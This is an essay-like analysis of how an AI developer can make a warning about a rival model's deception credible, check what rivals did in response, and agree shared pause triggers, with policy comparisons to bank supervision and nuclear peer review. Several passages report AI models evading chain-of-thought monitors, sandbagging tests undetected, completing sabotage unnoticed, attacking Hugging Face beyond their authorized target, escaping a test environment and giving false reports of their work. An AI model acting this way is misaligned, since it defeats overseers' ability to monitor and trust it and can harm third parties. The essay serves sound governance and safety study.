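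Amodei's September plan relies heavily on such outsiders. Evaluators embedded in a company, with access like an employee's, would check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for making commitments verifiable and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He writes in his second essay that Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators on these terms.

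Karpf objects that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties, which an evaluator such as METR can't. In a companion article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks more broadly whether the AI industry should police itself at all. The objection about penalties is strong if the aim is to make a company obey. An evaluator that only has to make a warning believable can do without penalties, but it must see the evidence and publish its conclusions.

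Evaluators' control over their own reports became a public dispute in October. *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026) reports that evaluators saw their independence threatened by OpenAI's and Anthropic's wish to control safety reports, by limits on access, and by cuts to what evaluators publish. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic are one example. But METR also publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report, at some risk to its working relationship with the company. A record of publishing findings that developers dislike is probably the best evidence of independence an evaluator can offer.

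The developer can make an evaluator's confirmation more credible by giving up some control. It could let the recipients of the warning choose the evaluator, pay the evaluator in advance regardless of the result, and promise not to end the evaluator's access because of a bad finding. It should keep the right to remove secrets but not to change the conclusion.

| Way to gain belief | Why a bluffer would avoid it | Main weakness | In the opening case |
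|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible tests | Rivals would soon see that the finding is false | A rival's clean result may only mean the test doesn't suit its model | Send the 100 scenarios and the scoring rules |
| Admitting the flaw in one's own model first | It makes the product look worse | It proves little about rivals' models | Report the 6% failure rate in the opening lines |
| Accepting a cost | A delay costs more if the model is sound | Outsiders can't easily measure the cost | Hold back the new model, and let an evaluator confirm it |
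| Independent confirmation | The evaluator may contradict the warning | The evaluator may depend on a company for access | Have one run the 200 held-back scenarios |

Reproducible tests are the best place to start, because a rival can run them and check the finding without having to trust the developer. They are also cheap and quick, whereas an outside evaluator may need weeks. Evaluators are most useful when the evidence is too sensitive to send to a competitor, or when the recipient, such as a government office with no technical staff, can't run the test itself.

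The developer can also remove some grounds for suspicion. It shouldn't send the notice in the same week as a product launch or combine it with a call for regulation. If it will gain from the warning in a way rivals are bound to see, it should say so in the notice.

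## Checking whether rivals changed anything

A rival can believe a warning and still do nothing. It can also fix the flaw for its own reasons and let the sender assume the warning worked. The developer in the opening case therefore has to find out what its rivals did and whether they would have done it anyway.

### A ladder of responses

A company can respond to a warning in five main ways, and each usually costs it more than the one before.

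| Response | What outsiders might see | What would show that the warning caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the warning | A reply or a public statement | It mentions details that only the notice contained |
| Testing for the flaw | A result in a reply or in the model's published safety report | The company used the notice's scenarios, or had no such test before |
| Fixing the flaw | Fewer failures in a later model | This failure becomes rarer while similar ones don't, or dated records show that the work began because of the notice |
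| Delaying a release | A launch later than planned | The company had set a date before the warning, and a record from the time gives the finding as the reason |
| Cancelling a release | A model that never appears | A similar record, and no better explanation, such as weak performance or high running costs |

When a company fixes a flaw after a rival's warning, the warning may not be the cause. Suppose companies fix 40% of flaws of a certain kind within six months without any warning, and 60% when a rival warns them. Then two of every three fixes that follow a warning would have happened anyway, so the chance that the warning caused a particular fix is one in three. Nobody has published the real percentages for AI companies, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

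### After the 2025 joint tests

When OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found areas where its models could improve. OpenAI said these areas "generally align with our own active research priorities" and pointed to progress in GPT-5 on sycophancy, false answers and misuse.

This is a clear acknowledgment, but it reveals little about whether Anthropic's findings changed anything. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the reports came out. It could have seen some results before the launch, but probably after it had done most of the model's training. OpenAI credits part of the progress on misuse to its own training technique, Safe Completions, and says that sycophancy was already a major concern.

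OpenAI could have written that sentence whether Anthropic's results changed nothing or moved misuse to the top of its priorities. A company also has a reason to say it already knew about a problem, because otherwise it would have to admit that a competitor pointed it out. Better evidence would have been OpenAI's priority lists from before and after the tests, or a retest of GPT-5 on Anthropic's scenarios.

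The Frontier Model Forum's claims about its private channel are even harder to assess. In its first-year report, the Forum says that shared information "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety, but it doesn't name any improvements. The phrase could mean that a company fixed a serious flaw within a day of a warning, or that an engineer found a rival's list of jailbreaks useful for a project already under way.

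### The 2025 statement on models' reasoning

In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the UK's AI Security Institute and several smaller organizations jointly warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on a hard enough task some of its reasoning must appear in text that a monitor can read.

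Developers can easily lose this advantage. They might reward reasoning that looks good, scale up RL until the text no longer resembles ordinary English, or adopt a design that lets the model reason without writing anything. The researchers therefore asked developers to do three things:

- build standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning
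- publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models
- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model

Developers made a good start on the first request. In December 2025 OpenAI described a set of tests in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. It later added results to the system cards of older models, going back to o3, and released data and code so that other developers could report the same measures. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that the industry adopt the researchers' requests as norms and that developers prefer, all else being equal, designs that need written reasoning.

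On the second request, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for five things:

- outside access to the model's raw reasoning and details of its design
- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it reflects the computation that the model actually performed
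- how much harmful behavior the monitor misses
- "uplift", or how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

All three companies fully reported uplift and partly reported the other four. They measured these things differently, so the results are hard to compare.

There is a fairly good case that the statement caused this reporting, since the system cards contain what it asked for and the timing fits. But its signers included senior staff at all three companies, who could have pushed for the same tests without it, and OpenAI had published research on monitoring reasoning in March 2025. The statement was also a warning from the industry's own researchers to their employers, rather than from one company to another.

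One practice may have spread from OpenAI to Google DeepMind. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published in March 2026, was the first to report uplift in a standard release. It compares monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both. Google DeepMind's October safety report for Gemini 4 Argon makes the same three-way comparison. Such a close match is better evidence of influence than a general promise to care about monitoring, though Google could have taken the design from published research instead.

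### What happened when monitorability fell

GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent test of the third request. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released the model and admitted in its *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

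Critics blamed the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that part of Astra passes information through the same layers several times without writing anything down in between. Studies have found that such designs can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so rivals have a strong reason to use them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

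Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the design. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki and one of Astra's critics, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had both signed the 2025 statement.

OpenAI didn't clearly break the third request, which asked developers only to consider monitorability alongside other evidence. The statement gives the example of a company that weighs whether to use a less monitorable design and documents its decision in the system card. OpenAI disclosed that monitorability had declined, argued that Astra was better behaved overall, and added monitoring to every use of the model with tools outside the company. But it didn't publish how large a decline would have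 stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the test results influenced the decision to release the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

The other companies reported some decline too. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. So the statement probably led companies to measure and publish more, but it didn't stop monitorability from getting worse.

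### The same training error at two companies

In 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen some of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's largest error exposed about 8% of the reasoning and affected three models, including Claude Mythos. At OpenAI, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

After Anthropic admitted the flaw, OpenAI tested for it, found it and reported it. Anthropic's warning may have prompted that test, but Redwood Research says only that OpenAI discovered the error by building an automatic detector and scanning old training runs, and mentions Anthropic's error in its review only as background. Knowing when OpenAI started work on the detector would help settle the question, because a start before Anthropic's first disclosure in February 2026 would rule out that disclosure as the reason.

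In a much clearer example of influence from the same episode, OpenAI revised its post after showing Redwood Research an early draft. The reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions. In a separate case in 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring after an outside review. This shows that access and publicity can change practice, but the reviewers weren't rivals.

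### Sycophancy tests after April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Any rival that read this could have looked for the same gap in its own checks.

The public record doesn't show that any rival changed its testing for sycophancy because of OpenAI's mistake. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy in summer 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, but Anthropic's researchers had been publishing such tests since 2022. Google said in November 2025 that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic, which implies that it was measuring sycophancy by then but doesn't show when or why it started.

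OpenAI's own response is much easier to trace. It withdrew the update within days, said which test was missing, and released its first public sycophancy evaluations with GPT-5. To trace a rival's response, a researcher could compare the rival's last system card before April 2025 with its next few. A new sycophancy test would be useful evidence, especially if the company explained why it added the test.

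### The releases of late 2026

In mid-September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. The table shows the main releases by the three leading companies around that time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
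| Mid-September | Leaders of the largest companies call for a slowdown |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| September 28 | Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 18 | Google DeepMind releases Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |

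The pace of releases doesn't seem to have slowed. Anthropic took 12 weeks to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and about 10 more to reach Fable 5.2. OpenAI took 8 weeks to go from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and about 10 more to reach GPT-6.2 Astra. Two gaps per company are far too few to show a trend, and the two companies' gaps changed in opposite directions.

The companies could reply that they never promised to stop releasing models. Huamani and Chan report that Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". This claim depends on what would have happened without the warnings, so release dates can neither confirm nor refute it. Models released that autumn were also probably far along by mid-September, and an effect on training would appear later. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, announced in November, may be an early example, although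 Anthropic was acting on its own chief executive's argument rather than a rival's finding.

Events in August are a better test of how a company responds to a rival's specific finding. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, and that it was slowing development and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A week later, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but OpenAI's finding and partial pause didn't visibly lead its closest rival to pause too.

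The hacking incidents of that summer may have had more influence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and Meta separately reported similar behavior in their own tests. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about safety. If OpenAI's disclosure led the others to search their records, it had an important effect. But one anonymous source is weak evidence, and the companies could have found the problem independently because they were running similar tests on similarly capable models.

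### Whether releases became safer without becoming slower

A rival that fixes a flaw before launch protects its users even if it releases on schedule. If companies responded to warnings this way, the steady pace of releases wouldn't matter much.

OpenAI has some evidence that Astra was safer than the model it replaced. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. On a test of prompt injection, the share of attacks that got through fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

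The decline in monitorability makes the simulation result harder to interpret. Suppose the older model misbehaves seriously 100 times and a monitor catches 90 of them. The monitor then flags the new model 45 times, half as often. If it still catches 90%, misbehavior has fallen by half. If it catches only 60% because the new model reveals less in its reasoning, there were 75 cases, and misbehavior has fallen by a quarter. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

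Even so, the improvement is probably real, because the drop from 48% to 0% is large and GPT-6.2 Astra later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. But OpenAI made these improvements after its own accident and tests. This shows that a company can make a model safer and still release it quickly when it has seen the failure itself, but not that a rival's warning would have the same effect.

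### Looking for a release that a rival's finding stopped

A search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no case of a developer choosing to delay or cancel a release because of a rival's finding. Several cases come close, but each had some other cause.

| Case | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Delayed a week before launch | OpenAI's wish for more safety tests |
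| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Offline for almost three weeks | A government order after Amazon reported a jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Launch postponed by weeks | US government concerns about cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Development slowed | OpenAI's own tests |

Fable 5 is the closest case, since Amazon develops its own models and its finding led to Anthropic's model being taken off the market. But this happened because officials acted on Amazon's warning. The government also played the main part in the delay to GPT-5.6, which Holmberg (2026) describes in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. In both cases, a body with power over the company raised the concern, and a competitor lacks that power.

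The 2025 delay shows how hard it is to prove why a company postponed a release, even when it had announced a date. Altman said OpenAI needed time to review high-risk areas. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open model, and some people speculated that OpenAI was afraid of being outshone. Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer* found no confirmation of this from OpenAI. The reason for the Astra delay was clearer, but its length was uncertain because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date.

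Finding no case is only weak evidence that none exists. A company that delayed a model because of a rival's private warning would have good reasons not to say so, since explaining the delay would reveal the flaw, credit a competitor and perhaps help people who sue. If 20 such delays had happened and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that none did. If each had a 20% chance, that figure would fall to about 1%. The search therefore makes it unlikely that such delays are common and openly explained, but it could easily have missed a few quiet ones.

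Researchers can study the causes of delays systematically when companies explain why they delayed a release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see how often regulation held models back in Europe. A similar study of warnings from rivals would need companies to record when they received each warning and what they decided in response.

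### What the developer can check for itself

The notice in the opening case asks rivals to report their findings within two weeks, so the developer doesn't have to wait for them to publish anything. A useful reply would give the number of scenarios the rival ran, the number of false reports and the model version. A reply like "We take this seriously and are looking into it" would show that someone had read the notice, but not that the rival had tested its model.

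The developer can also test the rival's released model with the 200 scenarios it held back, and repeat the test on the next model. A fall from 12 false reports to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the new model may be more honest in general. To check for this, the developer can also test for a kind of misbehavior that the notice didn't mention, such as cheating on a task that has an honest solution. If both fall by the same proportion, the rival probably made a general improvement, but if only false reports fall, the warning is a more likely cause. The developer shouldn't leave a serious flaw out of its notice just to create a comparison, since any mild failure it already measures would do.

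An evaluator with employee-like access could also look up when the rival's engineers first ran the test and what prompted them. Regulators can check some of this too. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a report by the time they launch a model, including five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, according to TNW. The report would help the office see whether a company had tested for false reports, but not whether a rival had suggested the test.

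The Frontier Model Forum could make the biggest difference for the least effort, because it runs the channel for the warnings. Each year it could publish how many warnings members had sent, how many recipients had tested for the flaw, how many had found it, and how many had fixed it or delayed a model. With six members and enough warnings, these totals wouldn't have to identify anyone. If members sent 40 warnings and recipients tested for only five of the flaws, the main problem would be getting companies to run the tests. If they tested for 35, found 20 and fixed two, the problem would be that companies rarely fixed the flaws they found.

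## Agreeing in advance what a shared warning requires

If the developer's warning succeeds, every frontier company will test its models, and each may find that both its own models and its rivals' give false reports. Each company can then excuse releasing its model by saying it is no worse than the rest. Whether they do this or hold back depends largely on whether they have already agreed on a trigger, meaning a test result that obliges them to act.

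### How a shared flaw becomes normal

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the developer emails its notice to Google and OpenAI separately, both know about the flaw, but neither can tell whether the other has read the message. If the developer presents the same finding on a call with both, each sees the other hear it, and the flaw becomes common knowledge between them.

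That can make both companies less careful. Before the call, Google might have feared losing customers if they learned that its model lied, but now it knows that customers have no better model to switch to and that OpenAI can't credibly criticize it.

Standards can slip like this without anyone deciding to be reckless. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, on the flight that killed its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, so the flights continued. Each safe return made the next case of damage easier to accept. The night before the disaster, engineers at the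 company that made the boosters argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group gradually comes to accept what its original standard would have ruled out. NASA's engineers compared each flight with earlier ones, so the process took years. AI companies can compare themselves with each other, so it may happen much faster. If its rivals have a 7% rate of false reports, a company may consider its own 6% rate normal the first time it measures it.

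### Why willing companies need the same knowledge

Common knowledge can also make restraint possible. A company that would stop if its rivals stopped can't safely act on a private worry, because it might be the only one to stop. The table gives made-up payoffs for one such company.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 10 | −30 |
| Company continues | 5 | 0 |

If the company is certain that its rival will stop, it should stop too, because stopping then yields 10 and continuing yields 5. But it would lose 30 by stopping alone, so it needs to be about 86% sure that the rival will stop. If it sees only an 80% chance that the rival has read the notice and taken it seriously, it will continue, and the rival may continue for the same reason. A call on which both accept the finding could remove that doubt.

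This works only if the company gains more from stopping together than from taking the lead. If continuing alone is worth 15 instead of 5, the company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, and common knowledge of the flaw gives it no incentive to stop. A penalty can restore that incentive. If any company that continues loses 10 through fines or lost contracts, continuing alone is worth 5 again and continuing together is worth −10. The company will then stop if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. An agreed trigger therefore has to make rivals predictable, and it also needs a penalty if taking the lead is worth more than stopping together.

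### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The three leading companies have instead written policies under which a rival's behavior can justify doing less. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival would already have raised the risk to the world, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

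Under its own conditions, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's, but that minimum could be low. If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 70%, OpenAI could drop to 71% and still meet this condition, though its filters would then let through 29 dangerous requests in 100 instead of 5. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a drop, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

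In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer uses them. This argument is convincing for protection against theft, since guarding one model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. It is much less convincing for the opening case, because a company that fixes its own model protects its customers whatever its rivals do.

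In a footnote to its policy before 2026, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The current Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest protections are only recommendations. Anthropic gives the same reason for this as for not pausing alone, which is that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Board approval is required, so there is at least a record of the justification.

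Each company's reasoning makes sense if it decides alone, but when three companies watch each other under policies like these, one company's cut in safeguards can justify the next one's. The companies could use the same comparison with rivals to commit to more, by promising to stop if named rivals do.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such an arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

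1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work too.
4. Developers analyze the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

An ordinary warning lacks step 3. A company that receives the notice doesn't have to weigh its sales against someone else's evidence, because it agreed to the required response when it joined.

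The four versions of the scheme that Felstead compared for antitrust risk also differ in who can hold a company to its promise. Only public pressure enforces a voluntary pause, while developers that sign a contract can enforce it against each other. A shared auditor can tell when a company should have paused, and a regulator can punish a company that ignores a legal duty to pause.

The scheme gives a developer about to release a model an incentive not to look for failures that would stop the release. A developer whose own release is six months away has the opposite incentive, because finding a failure would halt its rivals and do it little harm. An independent auditor reduces both problems.

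False alarms do a lot of harm because each one stops every company in the scheme. If five companies each run four tests a year on safe models, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is a 33% chance of at least one needless shared pause a year. Developers outside the scheme would keep working during that pause.

The scheme needs one change for the opening case. Alaga and Schuett designed it for dangerous capabilities, which rivals' models are likely to develop soon. But a tendency to deceive in one model is weaker evidence that other models share it, because safety training varies so much. A warning about deception should therefore require rivals to test their models, and only those whose models fail should have to stop.

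### The pacing proposals of 2026

The proposals of 2026 are mostly to slow development rather than stop it. In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if similarly misaligned, could take over much of the internet.

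Amodei also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. This treats a rival's failure as a reason for a company to check its own models, rather than a chance to say "we're no worse than the rest". But it isn't a trigger, since each company decides for itself what that requires.

Under the plan, once evaluators are working inside each company, companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and used it for alignment research.

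In the November essay, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes a law that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

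Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models' capabilities. The wait is an experiment and could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up.

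A fixed wait is easy to check, but it ends on a set date whether or not the model has passed a test. In the opening case, it would give researchers two weeks to notice the false reports but no agreed plan for what to do if they did.

Amodei expects good practices to spread because companies compete to look responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race, and that even its own safety standard is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company can lead the field on safety and still release a dangerous model. But he agrees with Amodei that a company that complies with AI law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. That would make it harder for companies to use an agreed standard as an excuse for such harm.

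OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on capability instead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on a series of thresholds and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that without shared rules, cautious labs fall behind, and say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a test environment. But Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

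They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

These drawbacks are serious in the opening case. Labs measure perplexity before RL begins, and the developer suspects that RL caused the deception, so two models with the same score could differ widely in how often they lie. If labs responded to the limit by doing more RL, the flaw might become more common.

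A perplexity limit would also only partly slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit made those companies put all their effort into other methods.

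*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would help competitors see where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Companies rarely state so clearly that a rival's disclosure prompted their own. However, neither company had to admit a flaw or delay a model.

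| Proposal | What sets it off | Who checks | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Pause related work, rivals included |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A company finishes training a much stronger model | Embedded evaluators could | Wait before using it to build the next one |
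| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | A model reaches a capability limit | Not specified | Show that safeguards are adequate before going further |

A rival's safety finding doesn't trigger either of the 2026 rules in the table, so a company could follow both without reading the notice in the opening case.

### The planned standards body

A standards body could require its members to act on a shared finding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing one before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan writes that the planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies first wanted federal oversight. The Information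 reports that they now plan to launch the body without it, possibly before the end of 2026.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

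Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the new authority and keep selling its models. Members could sign contracts giving the authority the power to hold back a release, but that would raise the antitrust problem again. The White House Accord doesn't fill this gap either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary.

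Critics object to developers writing the rules. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers should contribute their expertise but government must set mandatory standards. It says developers have backslid on their own safety commitments over the past year. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to regulate.

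If the companies choose the threshold for a shared warning after they have measured their models, they can set it just above the worst result. They should therefore set it before they test, or let someone else set it.

### What gave nuclear peer review its force

The American nuclear industry shows how reviews by other companies can come to matter. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to watch a plant's workers for about two weeks, and then gives the plant a confidential grade.

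Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO gained influence. Chief executives learned each other's grades at an annual meeting, so a poor grade was embarrassing. They also had a reason to care about other companies' plants, since another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. The law strengthened that interest by requiring every reactor operator in the country to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

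The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a plant with a poor grade costs more to insure.

The ultimate threat came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility that ran it made major changes only after the NRC closed the plant. The NRC did so in March 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the utility a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988.

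As with the utilities, a disaster at one AI company could bring strict regulation for all of them. But in INPO's early years, utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so they gained no customers when another company's plant closed. OpenAI would gain customers if Anthropic's best model went offline. This competition makes AI companies less willing to share bad news about themselves and more willing to exaggerate bad news about their rivals.

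A reactor also changes little between inspections, while the leading AI companies release a new flagship model about every ten weeks. And the NRC licenses every commercial reactor, but American AI developers don't need a general license to train or sell a model.

Insurance may be the easiest part to copy. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer that refused to test for a flaw its rivals had reported, and large customers could make the test a condition of their contracts. Either would penalize companies for continuing, as the penalty of 10 does in the earlier example.

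### A trigger for the opening case

The developer and its rivals could agree on a rule like the one below before anyone sends a warning. Because the rule would delay releases, they should ask for a law requiring it instead of signing an agreement among themselves.

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 8 false reports in 300 unseen scenarios where the model can't finish without breaking a rule |
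| Verifier | An outside evaluator that reproduces the original finding, then tests every company's newest model |
| Deadline | Each company gives the evaluator access within 14 days of the reproduced finding; missing the deadline counts as failing |
| Duty | Hold back any unreleased model that fails, keep it out of ordinary internal work, and warn customers about released models that fail |
| Permitted exceptions | Safety research in a sealed environment, and urgent security fixes to models already on sale |
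| Condition for resuming | No more than 2 false reports in 750 new scenarios |

With this threshold, a model whose true rate of deception is 1% has about a 1% chance of failing by bad luck. A model that deceives 6% of the time, as the developer's does, will almost certainly fail. The test is less reliable between those rates, and a model that deceives 3% of the time would fail about two times in three. To catch such models more often, companies would have to run more scenarios or accept more false alarms.

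The condition for resuming is stricter because the company has had time to train its model against the test. With two failures in 750 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.8%. A model whose true failure rate had fallen to 0.1% would pass 96% of the time. The evaluator should also read the model's reasoning, and examine its internal activity if it can, to check that the model isn't passing only because it recognizes the test.

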